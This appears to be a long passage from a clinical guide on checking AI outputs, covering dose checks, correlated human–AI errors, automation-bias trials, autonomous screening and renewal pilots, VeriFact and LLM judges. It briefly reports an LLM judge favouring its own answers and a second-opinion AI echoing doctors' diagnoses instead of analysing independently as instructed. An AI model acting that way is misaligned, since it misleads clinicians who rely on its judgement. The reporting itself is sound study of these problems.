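Repeating a question in a new conversation is slightly more useful. If the second answer gives a dose five times the first, at least one of them is wrong. But two matching answers prove little, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Barbonus and colleagues asked four chatbots from 2024 about the medicines of 100 older patients, then asked again eight days later. The quality of the answers hardly changed, but both times it was lower for patients with poorer kidney function.

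Consulting a second company's model can also reveal a disagreement. In the study of children's prescriptions, all four models were right in both test languages for only 23 of the 60 prescriptions. A clinician who consulted several would often have been warned of an error, but would still have needed another source to find out which model was right.

Models are also poor judges of each other's answers. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro repeat the physicians' comparisons. The models mostly agreed with the physicians about the best tool but ranked the other tools differently, and GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers. Combining the three models' votes did not help.

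### Why two checks can fail together

Multiplying two error rates gives the chance that both checks fail only if their errors are independent. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, illustrate this with a hypothetical hospital that compares clinicians' and a model's answers in 1,000 cases. The clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in

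0.095 × 0.075 ≈ 0.0071

or 0.71% of cases. In the example, both are wrong in 1.5%, which is 2.1 times as many.

| Cases per 1,000 | If errors were independent | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 7 | 15 |
| Only the clinician wrong | 88 | 80 |
| Only the model wrong | 68 | 60 |
| Both right | 837 | 845 |

The model gives the right answer in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinicians get wrong, so it is a useful second check. But it is also wrong in the other 15, about twice as many as the hospital would expect from multiplying the error rates. If both are wrong in different ways, their disagreement may still prompt someone to look further. An error is most likely to reach the patient when both give the same wrong answer, because their agreement looks like confirmation.

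The numbers are invented, but the problem is real. Amoei and colleagues trace the warning to a 1986 software experiment by Knight and Leveson. Engineers had assumed that separately written programs would fail independently, so running several versions would make a system safer. Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions through a million tests each and found that they failed together substantially more often than they would have if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had offered a simple explanation in 1985, which was that some inputs are harder than others, and even programs with different designs fail on them.

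Doctors and models can struggle with the same cases. Amoei and colleagues cite research on breast screening in which the cancers that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for AI. Two LLMs may struggle with even more of the same cases, because their developers train them on much of the same text. In a 2025 comparison on 2,133 written cases, also cited by Amoei and colleagues, the models' errors were more similar to each other than to physicians' errors.

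A hospital would struggle to prove that two checkers are independent. Suppose it accepts a model only if shared errors are no more than 1.2 times the number that independence predicts. At the error rates in the example, an independent pair would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. For a single fact, it is more practical to choose a source that fails for different reasons. A formulary entry can be out of date or contain a misprint, but it doesn't change with the wording of the question, and its editors wrote it without seeing the AI's answer.

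### A dose check, step by step

One of Claude's answers in the study by Hambrick and colleagues shows how to check a dose. The patient, a two-year-old girl who weighs 10 kg and is on continuous dialysis, needs the antibiotic meropenem. Claude recommends a continuous infusion of 320 to 400 mg a day, which it says is 13 to 17 mg/kg/h.

The clinician first checks whether the two versions of the dose agree. Dividing the daily dose by the child's weight, and then by 24 hours, gives

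320 mg/day ÷ 10 kg = 32 mg/kg/day, and 32 ÷ 24 ≈ 1.3 mg/kg/h

400 mg/day ÷ 10 kg = 40 mg/kg/day, and 40 ÷ 24 ≈ 1.7 mg/kg/h

The hourly figure in the answer is ten times too high to match the daily dose. Comparing the two figures requires no other source, but it can't show which one is right, if either is.

Next, the clinician looks up the dose. The entry has to be for meropenem by continuous infusion in a child on this kind of dialysis, because an entry for a child with healthy kidneys does not cover this case. The clinician also reads the units closely, since "mg/kg per dose" and "mg/kg per day" are easy to confuse. Instead of a formulary entry, this example uses the dose of 80 to 120 mg/kg/day that Hambrick and colleagues agreed on from published research.

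Working forwards from that entry and the child's weight gives the amounts in the last column.

| | Claude's daily dose | Claude's hourly rate | Reference dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| mg/kg/day | 32–40 | 312–408 | 80–120 |
| mg/kg/h | 1.3–1.7 | 13–17 | 3.3–5.0 |
| Total for this child in 24 hours | 320–400 mg | 3,120–4,080 mg | 800–1,200 mg |

Both of Claude's figures are wrong. The daily dose is at most half the reference dose, which could leave a serious infection untreated. A nurse who set the pump from the hourly rate would give at least two and a half times the reference dose.

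Claude also correctly scaled the dialysis flow to the child's size and used suitable equations for how the body clears the drug. Hambrick and colleagues warn that such equations can make a wrong dose more convincing. The clinician doesn't need to work through the equations, because comparing the final dose with the reference is quicker and a better test.

Before prescribing, the clinician confirms the child's weight in the chart and asks a pharmacist to calculate the dose again without seeing the first calculation. A dose for a small child on dialysis justifies that check even if the numbers now agree.

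### Does looking things up cancel the time saved?

Checking a single reference could use up all the time an AI draft saves. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) estimates that checking a reference such as "Smith et al., 2016" by hand takes two to five minutes, because the reader has to find the paper and confirm that it supports the claim. In the Stanford pilot, AI drafts saved doctors at most three minutes per discharge summary.

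Clinicians have fewer facts to look up if they delete references and general drug advice that a letter doesn't need. If a reference has to stay, software can use its PubMed number to find the matching paper in under ten seconds, but somebody still has to read at least the abstract.

Looking up the facts before asking for the draft also saves time. A clinician who pastes the formulary entry into the prompt has already done the lookup and can check the draft against the entry on the screen. Pasting it in may also prevent some errors, as supplying the rules did for GLM-4.6V, but it won't prevent all of them. GPT-5.4 still made arithmetic mistakes when it had the formula.

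AI tools can find sources quickly, but their advantage over an ordinary search is not always large. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, two PubMed searches found 41 relevant papers and 93 irrelevant ones. Perplexity found 42 relevant papers and far fewer irrelevant ones, but it took 44 prompts.

For a single question, such as the dose of one drug, the objection is correct, and the clinician should go straight to the formulary. If the clinician has to open it anyway, asking an AI tool first adds a step and a number that may stick in the mind.

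## Can AI be consulted on diagnosis and treatment?

Clinicians can usefully ask an LLM for a second opinion on a diagnosis or treatment, provided they first write down their own opinion and leave it out of the prompt. A clinician can look up the dose of an antibiotic in a formulary, but cannot look up whether a particular patient's fever comes from an infection, or whether surgery is worth the risk for a particular frail patient. They can only compare the AI's judgement on such questions with their own or a colleague's. That comparison is a weak check if the AI's answer has already influenced the person making it.

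### What wrong advice does to trained doctors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences led a randomised trial of this influence in Pakistan between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, reports that all 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Both groups could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and their usual references, but the researchers had planted errors in one group's recommendations for three of the cases.

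Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group had written them. The trial's registered plan, which MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* reproduces, gave 18 points for the most accurate top diagnosis and 9 for a reasonable alternative. Each plausible diagnosis on the list, each correct finding for or against it and each suitable next step earned at most one point. The overall score therefore depended heavily on the top diagnosis.

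| Measure | Correct advice | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages appear to cover all six cases, although only three included wrong advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the three cases with wrong advice was about twice as large, at 28 and 37 points. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

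The trial was small, and half of the cases came with wrong advice, far more than a good model would give. Every doctor had access to AI advice, so the trial measures the effect of wrong advice, not whether consulting an LLM is worthwhile overall. It also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. The training didn't fully protect the doctors from wrong advice.

Experience only partly protects readers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell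 from 82% to 46%.

### Who should answer first?

The obvious remedy is the third level of checking, where the doctor answers before seeing the AI's opinion. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), with 70 US doctors and a version of GPT-4 they had prompted to work as a partner. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other wrote down their answers, pasted them into the AI with the case, and could then revise them. In both groups, the AI could also compare its answers with the doctor's and comment on the differences.

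Doctors scored 75% on average with ordinary references, 82% when they saw the AI's analysis after making their own, and 85% when they saw it first. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the answers most likely to affect a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

The transcripts showed that when doctors answered first, the AI didn't always analyse the case for itself before considering their answers, although the researchers had instructed it to. They compared the AI's lists of five diagnoses with doctors' lists of three in 58 encounters, half from each group.

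| | AI answered first | AI answered second |
|---|---|---|
| AI's list included all of the doctor's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| AI's list included all of the doctor's next steps | 24% | 52% |

The AI that answered first had seen no doctor's opinion, so the researchers compared its lists with those of doctors in the other group. The 3% is therefore an estimate of how often the lists would match without any influence.

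The 48% is only 14 of 29 encounters, and all 58 encounters came from two of the six written cases. The researchers also chose this analysis after noticing the pattern in the transcripts. The exact figures may not apply to other cases or newer models, but the gap is too large to ignore. An AI that repeats the doctor's three diagnoses has only two places left for diagnoses the doctor hadn't considered. The second opinion was still useful. Doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12.

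### Answering separately

The doctor and the AI may each be swayed by the other's answer, so each has to answer without seeing the other's. The doctor writes down their diagnoses and plan, then starts a new conversation and enters only the findings. Asking "I think this is a tension headache, do you agree?" reveals the doctor's opinion, and so does pasting in a note that ends with the working diagnosis.

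Some evidence weighs against asking doctors to judge a case before seeing the AI's output. An abstract reproduced in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* reports an analysis of 52 clinical studies, in which clinicians gained more from seeing the case and the AI's output together than from judging the case first. Everett's AI-first group also made better decisions.

One explanation is that doctors who readily follow an AI will score well on average if it is usually right. They will also follow it more often when it is wrong, but a trial in which the AI makes few serious mistakes will hardly show this. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reported signs of overreliance when an AI made suggestions while doctors were interviewing simulated patients. For a condition that could kill the patient if the doctor missed it, protection against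 the AI's mistakes seems more important than a few points of average accuracy. But the case for keeping the doctor's and the AI's assessments fully separate is based more on reasoning than on trials. Everett and colleagues didn't test full separation, because their second-opinion AI saw the doctors' answers.

In this invented example, a 72-year-old woman has a new headache, and her scalp hurts when she combs her hair. The doctor and the LLM have made their lists separately.

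| Possible cause | Doctor | LLM | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tension headache | Yes | Yes | Keeps it on the list, but doesn't treat the agreement as proof |
| Overuse of painkillers | Yes | No | Keeps it, because she takes codeine most days, which the doctor hadn't typed in |
| Giant cell arteritis (inflamed arteries, which can cause sudden blindness) | No | Yes | Asks about jaw pain and changes in vision, and seeks specialist advice the same day if it still seems possible |
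| Bleeding around the brain | No | Yes | Asks about falls and blood thinners, then decides whether she needs a scan |

The most useful part of the comparison is the causes that only the doctor or only the LLM listed. The doctor had overlooked the most urgent possibility, while the LLM lacked a fact about the patient's medicines. Amoei and colleagues recommend asking an independent second clinician if an important disagreement remains after further questions and tests, since deferring to either the doctor or the LLM would defeat the purpose of having two opinions.

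### Do doctors and models make different mistakes?

The best evidence that they do is *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025). The study combined 40,762 lists of doctors' diagnoses for 2,133 written cases with lists from five LLMs that are now old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

Depending on the model, the LLM missed the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases. A single doctor listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases. Doctors missed the diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the LLMs listed it in 31% to 51% of those.

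Their mistakes were different but not independent. The model with the fewest misses missed 34% of cases, and doctors also missed about 70% of those, so both missed

0.34 × 0.70 ≈ 0.24

or 24% of all cases. If their misses were independent, the figure would be 0.34 × 0.49 ≈ 17%.

Zöller and colleagues then had a computer merge the lists by giving each diagnosis the score

score = Σ w/r

where r is its position on a list and w is the weight of whoever wrote that list, based on past accuracy. With equal weights, a diagnosis that is first on one list and second on another scores 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, which beats a diagnosis that comes first on only one list. When a doctor and an LLM were both wrong, they usually put different diagnoses first, so wrong answers tended to scatter while right ones accumulated. Adding one doctor improved every model's results, even though most of the models outperformed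 the average doctor.

The doctors and models never saw each other's answers, so the study shows what separate opinions can achieve but not what happens when a doctor reads the AI's answer. The platform chose its cases partly for their educational value, and Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they reported as an upper limit for ordinary practice.

Some evidence from real clinics supports using AI as a second check on clinicians' own work. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that reads clinicians' notes during the visit and warns them only when it detects a possible mistake. Their 2025 study covered 39,849 visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The study did not establish that these clinicians' patients recovered better, and OpenAI has an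 interest in the result.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that clinicians working with an LLM did not consistently outperform the LLM alone. Factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%, and three studies that measured time found no overall saving. Wang and colleagues consider the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

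These results don't necessarily conflict. A computer that merges two lists gives the LLM's suggestions full weight every time, whereas a doctor can ignore them.

### Severe errors are mostly omissions

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tests treatment advice using 100 cases in which doctors had asked specialists at Stanford for written advice. Specialists and other doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on a scale from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counts as an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counts as an error of commission. An error counts as potentially severe only if all three raters agreed that it could cause severe harm.

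In the current version of the study, which tested models from 2026, 2.9% to 24.6% of the advice contained a potentially severe error, depending on the system. More than 80% of these errors were omissions. Four AI tools that search the medical literature before answering had the lowest error rates.

Under the strict scoring, an action implied but not stated in a model's answer could count as an omission. Many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway. The figures therefore show what could happen if a doctor treated the advice as complete. Doing nothing carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, which was worse than following any of the systems.

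With so many omissions, the doctor's own plan is also useful as a list to check the AI's advice against.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 101 US doctors, each of whom wrote plans for six cases. Doctors did better when they could consult GPT-5.4 than with ordinary references, but they scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who used the AI exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case, and they left many of its good recommendations out of their plans. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have outscored both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's own answers.

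These doctors contributed something the model lacked, but lost much of the benefit by ignoring its sound advice. In Qazi's trial, doctors accepted too much of the AI's advice. Telling clinicians to trust AI less, or to trust it more, would fix one problem and worsen the other. They need a reason to accept or reject each suggestion, and writing their own plan makes it easier to see which suggestions are new.

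### The argument for letting AI act alone

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 alone did better than the doctors who used it. This suggests that when a strong model is used, the doctor's approval may make the result worse.

| Trial | Model | Doctors with AI, compared with ordinary references | Doctors with AI, compared with AI alone |
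|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | No significant gain | Worse |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | Better (82% or 85%, against 75%) | No significant difference (AI alone scored 87%) |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Better | Worse than many AI systems |

Two practical arguments also support using AI advice without approving each output. Wu and colleagues expect health systems to move towards auditing AI instead, because nobody can keep carefully reviewing so many recommendations. And many patients wait a long time for a specialist, so without an AI's unapproved advice they may get no advice for months.

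Whether approval helps depends on how often reviewers correct the AI's mistakes and how often they spoil its correct answers. If e is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, c the share of those that reviewers correct, and s the share of correct answers that they spoil, review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × s

The more accurate an AI system is, the fewer of its correct answers reviewers can wrongly change before review adds more errors than it removes. Suppose reviewers correct half of the AI's errors. If the system is wrong in 24.6% of cases, the worst rate in the NOHARM study, review reduces total errors as long as reviewers wrongly change fewer than about 16% of the correct answers. If it is wrong in 2.9% of cases, the limit is about 1.5%.

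This is the strongest reason to expect that doctors will eventually stop approving every case. But the formula treats all errors as equally harmful, and a reviewer who makes many harmless changes is still worth having if they stop one fatal mistake.

The trials in the table also leave out much of a doctor's work. In each trial, somebody had already questioned and examined the patient and written down the findings. An AI working alone would have to obtain these findings itself or rely on what the patient typed. According to EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning*, researchers whose model outperformed doctors in a 2026 *Science* paper still asked for trials with real patients before deployment. They also noted that current systems struggle with bedside assessment and interpreting scans.

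Models can also give worse advice when a case includes irrelevant details, which are common in real patients' accounts. Wu and colleagues wrote ten variants of each case by adding facts, such as an unrelated past illness, that specialists had agreed would not change the right advice. Every model did worse on the variants.

A second AI could replace some of the human checking, although neither AI can re-examine the patient. In the NOHARM study, having one company's model review another's answers worked better than having a model review its own, though only when the final reviewer was a strong model.

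### Eye screening and repeat prescriptions

AI already makes some decisions without a doctor's approval. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and indicates whether clinic staff should refer the patient. It does only this one task and isn't an LLM.

The main trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where staff without specialist training took the photographs. IDx-DR's results were compared with those of an independent reading centre, which used more detailed images. The targets, set in advance, were to detect at least 85% of patients with more than mild disease and to correctly rule it out in at least 82.5% of those without it. IDx-DR achieved 87% and 91%.

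It therefore missed about one in eight patients with the disease. That can be acceptable in screening because many people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye examination, and for those who return the next year, that screening may find the disease. A false alarm sends the patient to an eye specialist, who can correct the error.

Prescription renewals are less clear-cut. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The plan excluded some drugs, such as pain medications, and called for doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine.

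Renewing a prescription takes clinical judgment even though a doctor has already chosen the drug, because someone has to decide whether it is still suitable. A patient whose kidneys have deteriorated may not know that this matters. Doctronic reportedly showed the state that its treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. But urgent care is different work from renewals, and agreement with a doctor doesn't prove that either was right.

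The 250 reviews are more relevant but, like the small trials of discharge summaries, they can't rule out rare errors. If n renewals contain no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). For 250 perfect renewals, that is

3 / 250 = 1.2%

or 12 serious errors per 1,000 patients.

### What would justify removing the human check?

A health system that wants to remove the check should first show that the check achieves little. It can compare the AI's unreviewed decisions with the reviewed ones for the same patients, and have independent experts decide which were right. The results give e, c and s for its own staff and patients. The experts also have to look at the decisions the reviewers left unchanged, in case the reviewers are missing serious errors.

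The more serious the possible harm, the more cases the comparison needs. A hospital would need about 30,000 cases without a fatal error to show with 95% confidence that such errors occur in fewer than one in 10,000 cases. Few hospitals could do this alone, but a company that already handles millions of reviewed cases could.

Researchers should also test the AI on the kinds of patients it will see in practice, including those who describe their symptoms badly. If the AI's job will include collecting information from patients, it should do that in the test too. Researchers also need to measure how reliably it refers cases outside its task to a clinician, because an AI that is 98% accurate on average can still fail the patients who most need a doctor.

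None of the LLM studies described here meets these conditions for open-ended diagnosis or treatment. The eye-screening trial shows that a narrow task comes much closer to meeting them when it has one question, a firm reference standard and a later chance to correct mistakes.

Approval would also have to lapse when the system changes. Amoei and colleagues propose a new audit after any major update, because a new model can be more accurate on average yet fail more often in the cases that clinicians also get wrong. They would give named people the power to pause the tool. Clinicians would also continue to judge a sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer, because otherwise the hospital would have no way of noticing if the AI got worse.

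## What helps reviewers catch more errors before release?

Reviewers will probably catch more errors if they list the important facts before opening an AI draft, and if software takes them straight to the evidence for each statement in it. But no trial seems to have shown that either measure, or any other in the table below, helps clinicians catch more errors in AI drafts. The evidence for these measures comes mostly from software tests and individual cases.

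| Measure | Errors it should catch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Links from each statement to the chart | Additions and alterations | Hospitals use them, but nobody has published their effect on catch rates |
| Software that checks each statement | Additions and alterations | Tests against clinicians' labels |
| A list of facts the draft must include | Omissions | Tests with LLMs doing the checking |
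| Protected time for review | All kinds | No trial found |
| A safer save step | Errors that someone noticed but still filed | One reported case, no trial found |
| A second person | Doses and other high-risk items | No trial with AI drafts found |
| Patients reading the text | Errors about their own history | Individual reports |

### Links from the draft to the chart

After its study of hospital summaries, NYU Langone changed the tool so that every fact in a draft links to the clinical note it came from, according to Becker's Hospital Review. A doctor who doubts a sentence can open the note instead of searching for it.

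Checking a summary against a patient's notes can take a long time. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians checked 13,290 statements from hospital summaries against the patients' notes, with three clinicians judging each statement. The work took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement. At that rate, one clinician would need more than an hour to check a summary with 30 statements.

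Links make additions easier to find because an invented statement has no genuine source to link to. They also help with alterations, since the reader can compare the draft's wording with the original. But the reader has to check the whole sentence. In one example from Chung and colleagues, an LLM summary said a patient was intubated because of worsening septic shock, while the notes said it was for a procedure. A doctor who followed a link and checked only for the word "intubated" would have missed the error.

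Links from a draft's sentences to the transcript don't reveal omissions, because an omitted fact has no sentence to click on. Software could also highlight every part of the transcript that the draft doesn't use, though nobody seems to have tested this. It might help a reviewer notice that the draft left out an allergy mentioned in a ten-minute consultation, but nearly everything in a long hospital record would be highlighted.

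NYU Langone added its links after the study, so the study didn't measure their effect. The hospital plans a randomised trial that will give the summary tool to some clinicians and not others, then compare the quality of their notes and the time they take. That would test the tool as a whole. To measure the effect of the links, researchers would have to give reviewers the same drafts with and without them.

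Easier checking may not save time either. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians with an LLM summary of a patient's record did not answer questions about the patient significantly faster, although 87.5% thought the tool would improve speed. Some ignored the summaries after noticing what they took to be minor inaccuracies.

### Software that checks each statement

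VeriFact, a system that Chung and colleagues built at Stanford, automates part of the comparison between a draft and the patient's record. It splits the draft into separate statements and searches the record for up to 50 relevant facts for each one. An LLM then labels each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the record, and explains why. A statement that changes a fact in the record should be labeled "not supported", and one that only adds information missing from the record should be labeled "not addressed", but VeriFact tends to label both "not supported".

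HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports that in the final study, published in *NEJM AI*, VeriFact agreed with the majority vote of clinicians on 93.2% of statements, while individual clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5%. The two figures aren't comparable because a majority vote removes many individual mistakes, so they don't show that the software outperforms clinicians.

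Suppose that each clinician labels 94% of statements correctly, that there are only two possible labels, and that clinicians' mistakes are independent. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in

0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 0.89

or 89% of cases. Clinicians who agree with each other 88.5% of the time could therefore each be right about 94% of the time. VeriFact is probably about as good as one clinician at this task, which is still useful because it can check every draft.

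The 93.2% figure measures agreement with clinicians, not the share of errors caught. In one example, VeriFact marked 27 of a summary's 30 statements as supported. If those labels were right, a checker that approved everything would agree with 90% of them and catch no errors. Clinicians also often disagreed about which statements were wrong. When at least one of three clinicians marked a statement in an LLM summary as not supported, agreement among them was 31% to 34%. A two-to-one split gives 33%, so the three were probably seldom unanimous about an error.

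VeriFact also treats the chart as true, so it would approve a false diagnosis that an earlier AI draft had put there. It also can't find omissions. The test records came from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012 and were mainly intensive care notes and scan reports, so results may differ elsewhere (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*).

Agreement was lower for summaries written by people, at about 79% even with the two negative labels combined. One reason is that the doctors who wrote them knew things that weren't in the available notes. Chung and colleagues expect the same problem once a clinician adds information to an AI draft, so hospitals should run this kind of check before the clinician edits the draft. The clinician still has to read the unflagged sentences, but may be tempted to skip them.

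### Why automated checkers miss omissions

An LLM judge is a model that checks a draft against the source record for problems. The team that audited the three AI scribes tested such judges in an August 2026 companion preprint, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using 500 pairs of notes they had made to differ by a single error. In 298 pairs the error was an omitted fact, and in the other 202 it was an addition or alteration.

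Eight versions of a judge scored the notes in 495 of the pairs. Each version's accuracy was the share of pairs in which it gave the flawed note the lower score, with a tie counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5. Accuracy was 0.79 to 0.94 on additions and alterations but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

In practice, a clinic has no perfect version of a note to compare it with. Given one note at a time, the judge that flagged the most omissions flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete notes. Rewording the instructions or asking eight times instead of once made little difference. A judge that Composo, the lead author's employer, uses in its own evaluations did no better, scoring 0.52 on omissions.

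According to the researchers, an added sentence gives the model something to compare with the transcript, whereas the question "is anything missing?" does not. So they replaced that question with many specific ones. An LLM lists the facts in the transcript and then checks whether each one is in the note.

Two methods used an LLM to check consultation notes. The first worked in separate steps. An LLM listed about 38 facts per consultation without seeing the note, graded their importance, and checked the note for each one. It flagged the note if any critical fact was missing. The second method listed and checked the facts in a single prompt, using a model allowed to reason at greater length, and flagged any note that scored below 10 out of 10.

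The table compares both with the best of the eight ordinary judges. The last two columns show results for 261 notes from the audited scribes, of which 87 had a confirmed omission and 174 had no confirmed error.

| Method | Test pairs: notes with an omission flagged | Test pairs: complete notes flagged | Scribe notes: with an omission flagged | Scribe notes: no confirmed error, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
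| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Fact list, separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Fact list, single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| Single prompt, stricter threshold | – | – | 32.2% | 5.2% |

Listing the facts was clearly helpful on the test pairs, but even the better method missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission. On the scribes' notes, both methods raised far more alarms. Some may have been right, because the 174 notes had only passed the audit's strict standard and could still contain lesser omissions. With the stricter threshold, the single prompt caught only slightly more than the ordinary judge but raised about half as many false alarms.

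For a clinic, the last row is the most realistic. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, 15.4% of notes had a confirmed omission, or 154 in every 1,000. At the rates in that row, the software would correctly flag about 50 of the 154 and wrongly flag about 44 others. A clinician could work through these 94 notes but could not assume the other 906 were complete, because about 104 of them would have omissions.

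The separate steps cost about $0.45 per note, compared with about $0.05 for the single prompt, but they show the clinician which fact is missing. The single prompt gives only a score, so the clinician has to search for the problem. The separate steps were also poor at finding additions and alterations (0.66, compared with 0.94 for the best ordinary judge), because an invented sentence doesn't remove anything from the list. A clinic that uses them needs another check for invented content.

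Both methods nearly always failed when a fact missing from its expected place still appeared elsewhere in the note. The separate steps flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. The fact was usually under a different heading, where a hurried reader may not look.

### A fact checklist for people

A clinician can use the same method without software. The checklist below adapts it, but the studies behind the method tested LLMs, so its effect on how many errors people catch is unknown.

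1. Before opening the draft, list the facts it must include.
2. Mark those whose absence could change the patient's care.
3. Look for each fact in the section where the next reader would expect it, and mark it present or absent.
4. Add any marked fact that is absent or in the wrong place.
5. Then compare each sentence of the draft with the source record to find additions and alterations.

Listing the facts before reading the draft matters because a clinician who reads the draft first may list only the facts they have just seen. Marking each item separately probably matters too. When the researchers gave an LLM judge the list but asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. When they asked about each fact separately, it rose to 0.79. People may differ from LLMs here, but a clinician who glances at a list and decides that the note "looks complete" is also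 making one overall judgement.

An average score can hide a serious omission. A note with 37 of 38 facts scores 97%, even if the missing fact is a drug allergy. When the researchers flagged a note for any missing critical fact, they found 2.7 times as many omissions as when they used an average score with the same false-alarm rate.

Clinics should agree in advance which facts are critical. Without written criteria, two LLMs barely agreed on how important the same details were (0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With written criteria, agreement was 0.66, though this was between a different pair of LLMs grading a larger set of details. A GP practice might start with allergies, medicine changes, warning symptoms, the diagnosis given to the patient, and follow-up.

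In this invented example, a GP has seen a man with a skin infection on his leg.

| Fact the GP listed | Critical? | In the draft? | What the GP does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clindamycin gave him a severe rash | Yes | Only in the history, and the allergy section is blank | Adds it to the allergy section |
| The redness reaches mid-calf, and the GP drew a line around it | Yes | No | Adds it, so that a colleague can tell whether it has spread |
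| Flucloxacillin for seven days | Yes | Yes | Checks the dose against the prescription |
| Return the same day if he has a fever or the redness crosses the line | Yes | No | Adds it |
| He is worried about missing work | No | No | Adds it, because he may need a sick note |

This list has five facts instead of 38. A short list takes much less time but protects only the facts on it. For a long hospital stay, the doctor who knows the patient best should write the list.

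Clinicians could also write the list of facts and have software check the summary against it. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, which also describes the summary tool piloted at Stanford, tested this division of work. Clinicians chose the key facts for hospital cases, and several LLMs voted on whether a summary included each one. The LLMs' agreement with the majority view of seven physicians was 0.81 on the same scale from chance to perfect agreement, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. The purpose was to evaluate summaries in bulk, not to help a doctor who is about to sign one. But this division of work seems sensible, because clinicians decide which facts matter and LLMs only have to look for them.

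### Time to review

A clinic can protect time for review by scheduling it the way it schedules appointments. Clinicians quoted in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* described AI as moving their effort from writing to checking. If managers fill the time saved on writing with extra patients, clinicians have to fit the checking into whatever time is left.

A careful assessment can take much longer than clinicians usually have. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes research by Croxford and colleagues in which physicians took about ten minutes to score each summary of a patient's records. OpenAI's o3-mini took 22 seconds and gave similar scores. The physicians rated nine aspects of quality, so a doctor who only needs to find errors might be quicker, especially with a patient they know.

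No trial seems to have compared how many errors reviewers catch with and without protected time. Such a trial would be easy to run by giving reviewers the same drafts with planted errors and randomly assigning them either two or six minutes for review. Until then, it seems reasonable to spend the most review time where errors would do the most harm, and to avoid leaving forty letters for the end of the day.

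### Save steps and second readers

In the London case of a false diabetes diagnosis, the reviewer noticed the error but then saved the wrong version, so more review time would not have helped. A safer system would lock a draft as soon as someone marks an error in it, so that only a corrected version could enter the record.

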